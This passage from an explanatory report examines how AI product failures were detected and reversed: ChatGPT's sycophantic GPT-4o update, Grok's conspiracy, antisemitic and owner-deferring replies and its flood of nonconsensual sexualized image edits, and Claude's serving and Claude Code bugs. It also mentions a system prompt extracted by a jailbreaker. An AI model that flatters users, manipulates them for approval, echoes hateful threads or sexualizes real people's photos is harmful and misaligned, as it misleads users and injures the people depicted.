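OpenAI recognized the fault about three days after the rollout began and ended it after about five. Lambert put the whole episode at about 3.5 days, roughly the time from the end of the rollout to the rollback. OpenAI first publicly explained the cause on the day the rollback finished, so it withdrew the update without waiting for a complete diagnosis.

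The rollback took longer than a prompt edit because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults as it switched models. In the meantime, a new system prompt gave users some relief. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, announced the prompt as a "first fix" and wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Willison then compared the old and new prompts, which a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted from ChatGPT. OpenAI had replaced instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe" with instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

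OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording wasn't to blame, though Willison had at first believed from the comparison that it was. Other observers reported that the old wording had been in the prompt for much longer. The new wording was a temporary workaround.

Mikhail Parakhin, who had worked on Bing's prompt two years earlier, doubted that a prompt alone could undo sycophancy that training had built into the weights. Adler worried that telling a model not to be sycophantic might teach it to avoid only obvious flattery, which would make the fault harder to notice without removing it.

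### Who noticed first?

OpenAI's testers had doubts about this version before its release. Users then described the problem publicly before OpenAI decided to act. On Friday 25 April, the day the rollout finished, a user on X wrote that GPT-4o had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". Altman agreed and promised to fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). Dozens of ChatGPT users shared overly flattering answers on Reddit.

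The word "lately" suggests that the user on X was at least partly describing earlier versions. CTV News' *ChatGPT update pulled for overly supportive behaviour* reports that another user had complained in late March that ChatGPT now talked "like a youth pastor trying to act cool with the kids". In a post on Sunday 27 April, Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for making the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Fortune. So his reply on Friday doesn't prove that OpenAI had already recognized a new fault, though it clearly had by Sunday. The company was watching both user feedback and internal signals that weekend, and it has not said which of them convinced it of the problem.

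Users easily noticed the update's sycophancy because it was so crude. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, said people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was "really, really bad" at it. He expected future systems to flatter people more skillfully. If the update had made ChatGPT only slightly too agreeable, users might have posted far fewer screenshots, and the A/B test results would still have looked good.

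### Which version did OpenAI restore?

OpenAI wrote only that it had returned to "the previous GPT-4o version", and sources disagree about which version that was. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies it as the November 2024 snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-11-20. The Decoder's account of the New York Times investigation says that OpenAI restored the March 2025 version, which also had problems with sycophancy.

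OpenAI has not named the GPT-4o snapshot it restored, but the March version is much more likely than the November one. According to its release notes, the company reverted "the most recent update to GPT-4o", and the GPT-4o update listed before the April one is dated 27 March 2025. Going back to November would also have undone an update from January. The names may have caused confusion between the two versions. OpenAI released the March version to developers under the alias chatgpt-4o-latest and said that a dated model would follow in the coming weeks, so anyone looking for the last version with a date in its name could easily have landed on the November one.

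### OpenAI's two explanations

In its short first explanation, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The explanation didn't mention any test, the testers' doubts or the decision to launch despite them. Willison called it "relatively thin", and Mowshowitz thought it suggested that OpenAI had learned little. Around the same time, Joanne Jang, the head of model behavior, answered questions on Reddit. According to VentureBeat, she said that the flattery was unintentional and acknowledged that giving too much weight to short-term feedback had been a mistake. The Times reported that her team had warned against the launch, but VentureBeat's summary of her answers doesn't mention a warning.

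Three days later, OpenAI published a second explanation that covered most of what the first had left out: the combined changes, the new reward signal, the test results, the testers' unease and its reasons for launching the update. OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update properly, because it had expected the effects to be subtle. Willison was delighted and compared the document to a good postmortem of a service outage.

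Criticism of the first post may have encouraged OpenAI to publish a second, more detailed one, but it probably wasn't the only reason. Altman had promised on 27 April, two days before the first post appeared, that the company would share what it learned. On 29 April he again said that more would follow "in the coming days", in a post that Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces.

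OpenAI's fuller account did not satisfy critics who objected to training on user approval. Emmett Shear, who had briefly been OpenAI's interim chief executive, argued that a company should never take its reward signal from users, because a model that learns from their approval will learn to manipulate them. Lowe thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI had said on 29 April that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but neither that statement nor the fuller account committed it to stop rewarding models based on thumbs ratings, which had helped produce the withdrawn model.

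## How were Grok's failures of 2025 and 2026 stopped, and what did the company count as a failure?

In May 2025 Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, and in July it praised Hitler. xAI traced both failures to faulty instructions and ended each one within a day. Around the turn of 2026, users had Grok edit photographs of real people to undress them. X, the social network that xAI owns, announced a block for all users two weeks later. xAI had been slow to treat those pictures as a fault in its product.

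Much of what went wrong happened in public. Users ask Grok questions by tagging its X account, @grok, in a post. According to PolitiFact, the chatbot often answers with a short post that other people can read.

### The South Africa replies of May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, someone changed the system prompt for Grok's replies on X. Users then began to get paragraphs about "white genocide" in South Africa, the conspiracy theory that there is a campaign to kill white people because of their race. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes examples, collected by Wired, of users asking about a streaming service's new name or a baseball player's salary. The answers often started on topic and then changed the subject. An instruction in the system prompt could easily have this effect, because the system prompt accompanies every question.

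Grok mentioned the instruction in one reply, writing, "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real" (Thompson, 2025, *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims*). Platformer warned against trusting such statements, since chatbots can invent explanations of their own behavior, but xAI confirmed the gist of Grok's statement a day later.

xAI gave the start time, but the end time is less exact. Platformer reports that the replies stopped "within a few hours" and that many were deleted. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Short Circuits With White Genocide Rants* reports that most were gone by Wednesday afternoon. If the deletions came after the repair, the fault lasted less than 15 hours.

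xAI published its explanation late on Thursday, having ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that, by xAI's account, someone had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI did not name the person.

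In *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, Gizmodo suspected that Musk had made the change himself. The day before, he had shared a post claiming that rows of white crosses in South Africa stood for murdered white farmers, and Grok had told users that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. Gizmodo acknowledged that it had no proof and that an employee might have made the change to please him.

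It was the second such episode in about three months. In February, users had discovered an instruction that stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed a former OpenAI employee for it. This time the company said it would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed.

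### Sixteen hours in July

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". By the following Tuesday, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. It made antisemitic remarks about a user's surname and said Hitler was the right person to deal with "anti-white hate". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), an NPR report, says Grok seemed to stop posting public text answers that afternoon. It kept posting images for a while, then stopped that too.

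xAI's account appeared in the night of 11 to 12 July, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had updated code "upstream" of the model, meaning code that runs before the model produces its answer. The update brought back a set of old instructions that xAI had retired. It was live for 16 hours, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. on 8 July.

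xAI identified three harmful lines. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response. The last asked for an engaging, human-sounding reply that did not repeat what the post had already said. Together these could turn a hateful thread into a request for more hate. The model received the earlier posts along with an instruction to match their tone, and it was supposed to add something new. Microsoft had blamed a similar copying of tone for some of Bing Chat's hostile replies.

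xAI said it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines. In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system and check whether the behavior goes away. Such tests are better evidence than Microsoft or OpenAI offered for their explanations, although xAI published only its conclusions, not the test outputs.

Critics found xAI's explanation too convenient. NPR traced the behavior to a different change, made to Grok's published prompt over the weekend of 5 and 6 July. The new line told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported. xAI removed it on Tuesday 8 July, as the scandal broke. Engadget also noted that some of the Nazi references came without prompting, which an instruction to copy other people's tone does not easily explain.

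The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called xAI's explanation "a flimsy excuse" and blamed Musk's efforts to build his own politics into the model, citing his stated wish to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts". It also noted that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims, but now only if empirical evidence supported them.

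The timing supports xAI's explanation. If the weekend line had been enough to cause the outburst, it should have begun on Sunday or Monday, not on Tuesday after the code change. xAI also put a similar line back, which would have been reckless if it believed that line was the cause. But the two changes may have worked together, because a model already instructed that it may be politically incorrect may be more easily influenced by a hateful thread. If xAI's engineers left the weekend line in place while they removed the old lines one by one, the old lines would look like the sole cause even if the outburst had needed both.

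The technical account also doesn't address The Decoder's broader complaint. Someone at xAI had written the retired instructions, including the one about offending people, and the company had presumably used them. xAI explained how they came back but not why it had wanted them.

The episode also tested the remedies from May. Because xAI had published the prompt, reporters found the weekend line within days. But if xAI's account is right, the lines that caused most of the harm came from old text that an engineer reactivated while changing code. Someone who read only the published prompt could have missed them, and a review of prompt edits might have missed them too. As for monitoring, xAI said it saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but Grok kept posting until about 3 p.m., at least three hours later.

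### The prompt fixes of 15 July

xAI removed the old code, reorganized the system around it and put the new prompt on GitHub. On 15 July it announced fixes for two further problems in its new model, Grok 4, which Willison matched with the recorded changes to the prompts.

The first occurred when a user asked Grok for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web, found the viral jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer. The second occurred when a user asked what it thought about a topic. Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that it was xAI's product, and then searched for what Musk or the company had said. The Decoder reports that Grok 4's written reasoning had shown it looking up Musk's posts on the Middle East, immigration and abortion.

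xAI responded to both with more text. One new line required answers to come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Another told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added "even when asked" to that instruction, presumably because the first wording had left a gap.

Engineers can add or remove such a line in an afternoon, but it covers only one kind of question and doesn't change the model's underlying tendency. xAI seems to have recognized this, because it also said it intended to correct the searches for Musk's views by changing the model itself.

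### How image editing became a flood of sexualized pictures

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) describes the editing tool as a new feature. A user could reply to someone else's photo with a short request, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, found that 97.5% of replies tagging Grok were responses to another person's post, though that figure includes ordinary questions as well as image requests.

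Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before his post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many.

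Outsiders noticed the images almost at once. According to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, the AI detection company Copyleaks estimated on 31 December that about one nonconsensual sexualized image per minute was appearing in the stream it observed. The international press was covering the story by 3 January. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself.

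Three groups counted the images. Bouchaud collected 20,000, classified them with one of Google's Gemini models, and confirmed the proportions by checking 100 by hand. The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then reviewed some by hand. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, used AI to help classify a random sample of about 4.6 million public images.

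| Who counted | Images examined | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud, AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None given |
| Conger and colleagues, New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65% | 3 million in 11 days |

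Most of the gap between 41% and 65% probably comes from different definitions, since the Times counted only women and called its estimate conservative. Almost none of it comes from chance, because in a random sample of 20,000, a share of 65% is accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points. None of the methods could establish whether the people in the pictures had consented, because they classified the pictures without asking those people.

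The figure for children is much less certain. The Center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Age is also hard to judge from a picture. Bouchaud manually reviewed the images in which Gemini had classified someone as 18 or younger, and identified 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing. That is less than a third of the Center's rate, though the two studies covered different days and used different definitions.

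### The restrictions, one by one

- 8 January: X limited image creation through the Grok account to people who paid for certain premium features. The number of images fell sharply.
- 14 January: X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for paying users as well. According to Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026), it also promised to stop all Grok and X users from creating such images in places where they are illegal.
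- 15 January: The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the editing block was not yet working.
- 22 January: Conger and colleagues wrote that the Grok account now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

It is unclear when, or whether, the app and website fully stopped producing such pictures. In October 2026, Ofcom wrote that xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, had blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothing on the standalone service around the time the investigation opened in January. That seems to contradict the Times. Both could be right if the block applied only in certain countries, as the promise of 14 January suggests, and the reporters tested from elsewhere. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal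 content* mentions that Reuters had found Grok still making sexualized images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

### When the company does not see a fault

In July, xAI silenced Grok within hours of spotting a problem. In January, eight days passed between Musk's post and the first restriction, and another six before the announced block. X could have switched off image editing while it built a precise filter, as Google did with Gemini's images of people. Such a filter takes longer to build than the prompt edit that can change Grok's text answers.

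The company's first public responses suggest that it thought the problem lay more with some users than with Grok. TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour* (2026) quotes an X spokesperson's warning that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 6 January, X's head of product celebrated record engagement without mentioning the images. By 3 January, the Grok account had posted what looked like an admission: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." xAI's staff sometimes use that account, but most of its posts are the chatbot's output, so it is hard to tell whether the company had admitted anything.

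Punishing users one at a time could not keep up with a tool that made thousands of pictures an hour. X had a point that users were responsible for their requests, but Grok's own account published the pictures. The Times estimated that Grok posted an average of 200,000 sexualized images of women a day. At that rate, it posted about a million in the five days between the "lapses" post and the first restriction.

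The first restriction also showed how X understood the problem. Charging for the feature reduced the number of people who could make the pictures, but paying users could still make the same ones. Helen Hayes, who chairs the House of Commons Education Committee, criticized X for charging for part of the service instead of stopping it immediately, according to FE News' *MPs ‘deeply alarmed’ by Grok AI images, says Education Committee Chair*.

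The May and July failures were easier for xAI to recognize because Grok was doing something the company had not asked for, or at least would not defend. In January, Grok did what users requested, the owner had joined in, and traffic rose, so an engineer watching usage figures would have seen a success. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under EU law assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

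Vergnolle concludes that the company deliberately removed safeguards or chose not to build them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The evidence for neglect is strong, but her claim about motive is harder to establish, because a very small team might have missed the danger rather than chosen to accept it. X has done little to settle the question. When a parliamentary committee asked what guardrails prevented Grok from facilitating violence against women and girls, X listed safety training, system prompts and filters in its reply, *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing* (Fernández, 2026), but did not explain why these had failed in January.

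### Public posts and private chats

Researchers could count the images within days because Grok had posted them on X, where anyone could collect a sample. Outsiders saw ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 only when users shared screenshots. Sexualized pictures made in private are even harder to detect, because the person who asked for the picture has no reason to complain and the person shown in it may never learn that it exists.

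None of the three counts covers Grok's app or website, so the total for private use is unknown. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material, found people had used the app to generate sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. X restricted the public account first, and the Times found the app and website still open a week after the main block.

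British law has a similar gap. Ofcom said on 3 February that the Online Safety Act generally does not cover an image that a chatbot creates for one user, unless the image is pornographic, draws on a web search or can be shared with other users of the service. Ofcom could therefore investigate X for spreading the images, but not the standalone Grok service for creating illegal ones. By October it had reached no finding against X, though its discussions with SpaceXAI had led the company to block pornographic image generation on standalone Grok for people in Britain.

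## Why did faults in serving and product settings take weeks to find?

Grok's worst output appeared in public posts that anyone could count, while Claude's users complained more vaguely that it had become worse. Many of them thought so in August 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, and both times they were at least partly right. In 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving stack degraded some answers, one of them for about six weeks. Three changes to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had a similar effect between 4 March and 20 April 2026. Anthropic traced none of these six faults to the models' weights.

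### Three server bugs, August and September 2025

The first bug was in the routing. Anthropic was preparing to offer its Sonnet 4 model with a context window of a million tokens, which would let it take in far more text at once. From 5 August, the router sent some requests of ordinary length to the servers for this version, and those users got worse answers. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic among servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic did not explain why servers configured for long texts gave worse answers to short requests.

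The routing was also "sticky", so if one message went to the wrong server, the user's next messages probably went there too. This made the fault much worse for a few people and invisible to most. Suppose a thousand users each send 20 messages, and 0.8% of the 20,000 messages are misrouted. If the errors are random, about 150 users get at least one bad answer, usually only one. If the routing is perfectly sticky, eight users get 20 bad answers each and the other 992 get none. The real system was somewhere in between. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted.

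Anthropic deployed the corrected routing on 4 September, but the rollout took another two weeks. Amazon's cloud received the fix last, and the error had never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests there.

The second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers, which use Google's AI chips. A feature meant to make the servers faster occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the company's largest models at the time, until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic identified the problem and rolled back the change.

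Anthropic seems to have withdrawn the faulty change from Opus before it understood what was wrong. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) reproduces a 29 August status notice in which Anthropic reported lower-quality and malformed answers from Opus 4.1 and blamed an update to its serving stack. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, calculated from the notice that the problem had lasted 56.5 hours. The dates match those of the stray characters, so this was almost certainly the same bug. If so, Anthropic left it running on Sonnet 4 for another five days.

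### How an old workaround hid the third bug

The third bug was in a compiler, a program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chips. It could make Claude skip the most probable next word. The bug had existed for some time, but an unrelated workaround had kept it from affecting users until August 2025.

Claude's sampling code picks each token at random from the most probable candidates. It ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%. The models are too large for a single chip, so the code has to combine probabilities from many chips to produce the ranking.

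In December 2024, engineers found that this code sometimes dropped the most probable token when the "temperature" was zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable one. The engineers added a workaround for that case.

By August 2025, they had traced the loss to a mismatch in numerical precision. The models computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. In a simplified example, the most probable token has a probability of 0.4010, which rounds to about 0.4004 in 16 bits. If one step finds a maximum of 0.4010 and the next uses the rounded values and discards everything below that maximum, it will discard the most probable token.

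On 25 or 26 August (its postmortem gives both dates), Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch. The engineers also removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. But the workaround had been hiding a second fault in approximate top-k, a step that finds the most probable tokens. This method saves time by allowing errors among the least likely tokens, where they hardly matter. Because of the compiler bug, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and left out the most probable token. Without the workaround, these errors reached users.

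Losing one candidate token can do a lot of damage to a response. If a model is completing "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 97%, removing "Paris" forces the code to choose among candidates that together had only 3%, and the model then continues from the wrong word.

The bug was also very hard to reproduce, because the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. It appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that the chips process together). It could also appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

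Anthropic first observed the bug in Haiku 3.5, a small, cheap model, and rolled back the new code there on 4 September. It later noticed that users were reporting similar problems with Opus 3, and rolled back the code for that model on 12 September. The engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code there too as a precaution. They also replaced approximate top-k with an exact calculation. Speed had been the main reason for using the approximation, but they found during the investigation that the exact version was no longer much slower.

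Anthropic's notices to users show that it worked this out gradually. In *Model output quality* (2025), the 9 September entry described two bugs as resolved and said the routing error had ended on 4 September, although that fix was still rolling out. The entry also mentioned continuing reports about Opus 4.1. Three days later, Anthropic added that the second of those bugs had also affected Opus 3. It published the full account of three bugs on 17 September.

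### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code lets a model read a programmer's files, edit them and run commands. Part of it is a program that runs on the user's computer and normally updates itself. The three changes also affected Claude Cowork, a product built on the same software. They did not affect developers who sent requests directly to the API.

The first change concerned reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, the default in Claude Code was "high". Some users complained that the model thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic explained in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that medium effort had done slightly worse in its tests but was much faster on most tasks. The company made medium the default on 4 March.

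Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The changelog entry for that day, as VentureBeat describes it, mentions business customers and people paying through the API but not individual subscribers, so some subscribers may have waited longer.

The second change was supposed to make it cheaper to resume an old session. Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of each recent conversation, called a cache, to avoid reprocessing the whole text for every message. If the user is away for long enough, the servers delete the copy, and the next message is slow and expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* recounts an extreme example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. A user who returned after an hour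 to a 900,000-token conversation could spend a significant part of their usage allowance on a single message.

On 26 March, Anthropic began removing the model's older reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was meant to do this once, when the user returned, and then keep all new reasoning, but a bug made it do it on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, even its reasoning about that task disappeared.

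This mattered because the model uses its earlier reasoning to keep its work consistent. For example, Claude might decide not to change a function because another part of the program depends on it. A turn later, the conversation still contains the edits but not that reason, so Claude might change the function after all. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

Removing the reasoning also changed the text of the conversation on every turn, so it no longer matched the cached copy and the servers had to repeat more of the processing. Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. The change was meant to reduce processing but probably increased it. The company fixed the bug on 10 April.

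The third change was an instruction to be brief. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, and the model tended to write at length. On the same day, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a command). The line also limited final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

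Anthropic's engineers found the problem with the instruction to be brief while investigating the other complaints. They removed parts of the system prompt to measure their effect, as xAI had done with Grok's instructions, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. On one evaluation, the instruction lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. A single evaluation doesn't show that Claude's coding became 3% worse overall, but a loss of quality was plausible because Anthropic had already observed that Opus 4.7's wordiness made it better at hard problems.

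InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after the announced reversal. The user quoted the words "short and concise", which differ from the line that Anthropic withdrew, so the company may have removed that line and left others in place.

### A similar fault that OpenAI identified in minutes

Not all serving faults take weeks to find. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to give incoherent answers. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes this to an optimization that introduced a bug in the step that chooses the next token. The code for this step gave incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics chips, so ChatGPT chose slightly wrong tokens.

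OpenAI announced at 23:40 UTC that it was investigating, and seven minutes later that it had identified the issue and was working on a fix. By 00:59 on 21 February it was monitoring the result. Its status page now lists ChatGPT as working normally again at 07:14, while Gizmodo reported that the failure ended at 11:14 a.m. Eastern time, or 16:14 UTC. Either way, it was over within 17 hours of the first notice. The seven minutes do not include the time OpenAI took to notice the bug, and OpenAI did not give the hour at which the bug went live.

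The cause of ChatGPT's gibberish closely resembled Claude's compiler bug. Both faults were in the calculations that choose the next token, and both depended on the hardware configuration. They differed mainly in what users saw. ChatGPT's output was clearly not just a weak answer, and because it was nonsense made of real words, it suggested a fault in how tokens were chosen. When Claude's bug dropped the most probable token, Claude could still produce a fluent sentence, or code that failed for no obvious reason.

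Stray Thai characters are as obvious as gibberish, but Anthropic took eight days to stop the bug that produced them on Sonnet 4. Only a small share of users saw the characters, and others were complaining about different faults at the same time. How quickly a fault is found therefore seems to depend on how often the symptom appears and what else is going wrong, as well as how strange the symptom looks.

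A narrow fault can also be quick to find. In April 2026, Anthropic's API gave worse answers to some requests for structured output, which must follow a format that other software can read. *Incident History*, a copy of the company's status notices, shows that the problem lasted just under ten hours. It affected only requests for structured output, so engineers probably had few possible causes to check.

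### Why the Claude faults stayed hidden

Overlapping faults made both episodes harder to diagnose. Engineers usually look for a change that went live when the complaints began, then check whether the complaints stop after they withdraw it. At the end of August 2025, all three server bugs were active, each with its own symptoms and affecting different models. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the routine change in load balancing. On 7 April 2026, the company restored high effort, but it did not fix the caching bug until three days later. Anyone with a long session could have kept having trouble and concluded that effort had nothing to do with it.

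Complaints about usage limits were especially confusing because a subscriber who ran out of allowance in April could have been affected by any of three changes. The caching bug went live on 26 March. The same day, an Anthropic employee announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour allowances faster during peak hours, and he expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have reached before. VentureBeat also reports that on 6 March the company had changed how long Claude Code kept some cached text, and that one user blamed this for higher costs.

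In 2025 Anthropic ran benchmarks and tried changes on small groups first, but its evaluations didn't show the decline users were reporting. Anthropic believed one reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, if a wrong token causes a command to fail, the model can read the error message and try again. A test that checks only whether the final program works would still pass, even though a user would have waited longer and paid for more tokens.

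Averages can also hide a fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude solves 80% of tasks on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall success rate falls by only 0.16 percentage points. When 16% do, it falls by 3.2 points, which might still look like noise unless the test is very large. A test that bypasses the router used for customers' requests can't detect a routing error at all. Anthropic later promised to test its live systems continuously to catch errors like this one.

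The caching bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and an automated test that runs from start to finish would never be idle that long. Engineers later had two Claude models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is only weak evidence that the newer model would have prevented the problem, because Anthropic didn't report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raises on working code.

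Many Anthropic employees were also using a different version of Claude Code, where the company tests new features. An internal experiment with message queuing made the caching bug harder to reproduce. Even when engineers tried the public version, an unrelated change to how the program displayed the model's thinking suppressed the bug in most sessions. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

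OpenAI had run into the same difficulty with Codex, its programming tool. In the autumn of 2025, users complained that Codex had become worse, but its developers saw no sign of this in their own work or in their main statistics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) explains that OpenAI moved all its employees to the public setup and removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of a system on or off. It also improved the tool for reporting problems so engineers could trace a bad session to the machine that produced it.

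The investigation found no single large fault. It did find some older hardware that performed slightly worse, problems with how Codex summarized long conversations, and a sampling bug that made answers switch languages in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Tibo thought a combination of small faults and changes in how people used Codex explained the complaints.

But OpenAI had missed at least one fault. An outside developer, John Zachary Fitch, found that a security change released on 1 October 2025 had stopped Codex from passing certain settings to the programs it started. Those programs could then load the wrong software libraries and run much more slowly, often without an error message. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

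Anthropic's privacy rules also made the faults harder to find, because they limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not reported as feedback. These limits protect users, but they often kept engineers from seeing the answers people were complaining about. Online posts described symptoms but didn't include the full exchanges engineers needed to reproduce them.

When users did share their conversations, engineers could be much more specific. In April 2026 Cherny, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, told one user that he had read five transcripts using feedback numbers the user had supplied. The sessions had all been set to high effort, which ruled out the new default as the cause. Claude had made up details, including a version number and a list of software packages, on turns where it had done no reasoning. Cherny suspected "adaptive thinking", a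 feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn.

Both times, the early reports also looked like ordinary complaints. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes one user who found Claude Code "superficial and stupid" and another who couldn't tell whether the trouble came from the model or from a very long conversation. Willison had said in August 2025 that reports of a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded, and Anthropic couldn't at first tell the new reports from the usual variation in feedback.

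In 2026 Anthropic also already had an explanation for the complaints, which may have delayed the search for other causes. In early April Cherny attributed much of what users were seeing to lower effort, adaptive thinking and a change that hid the model's thinking. Lower effort was a real cause, but it could not explain the effects of the caching bug. VentureBeat's article of 13 April covers the company's responses at length but does not mention that bug, which Anthropic had fixed three days earlier. The company described it in the postmortem on 23 April.

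Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that some users felt "gaslit". In her account, Anthropic first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then described some of the changes as improvements for users. Anthropic rejected the accusation that it had not been open about the problems.

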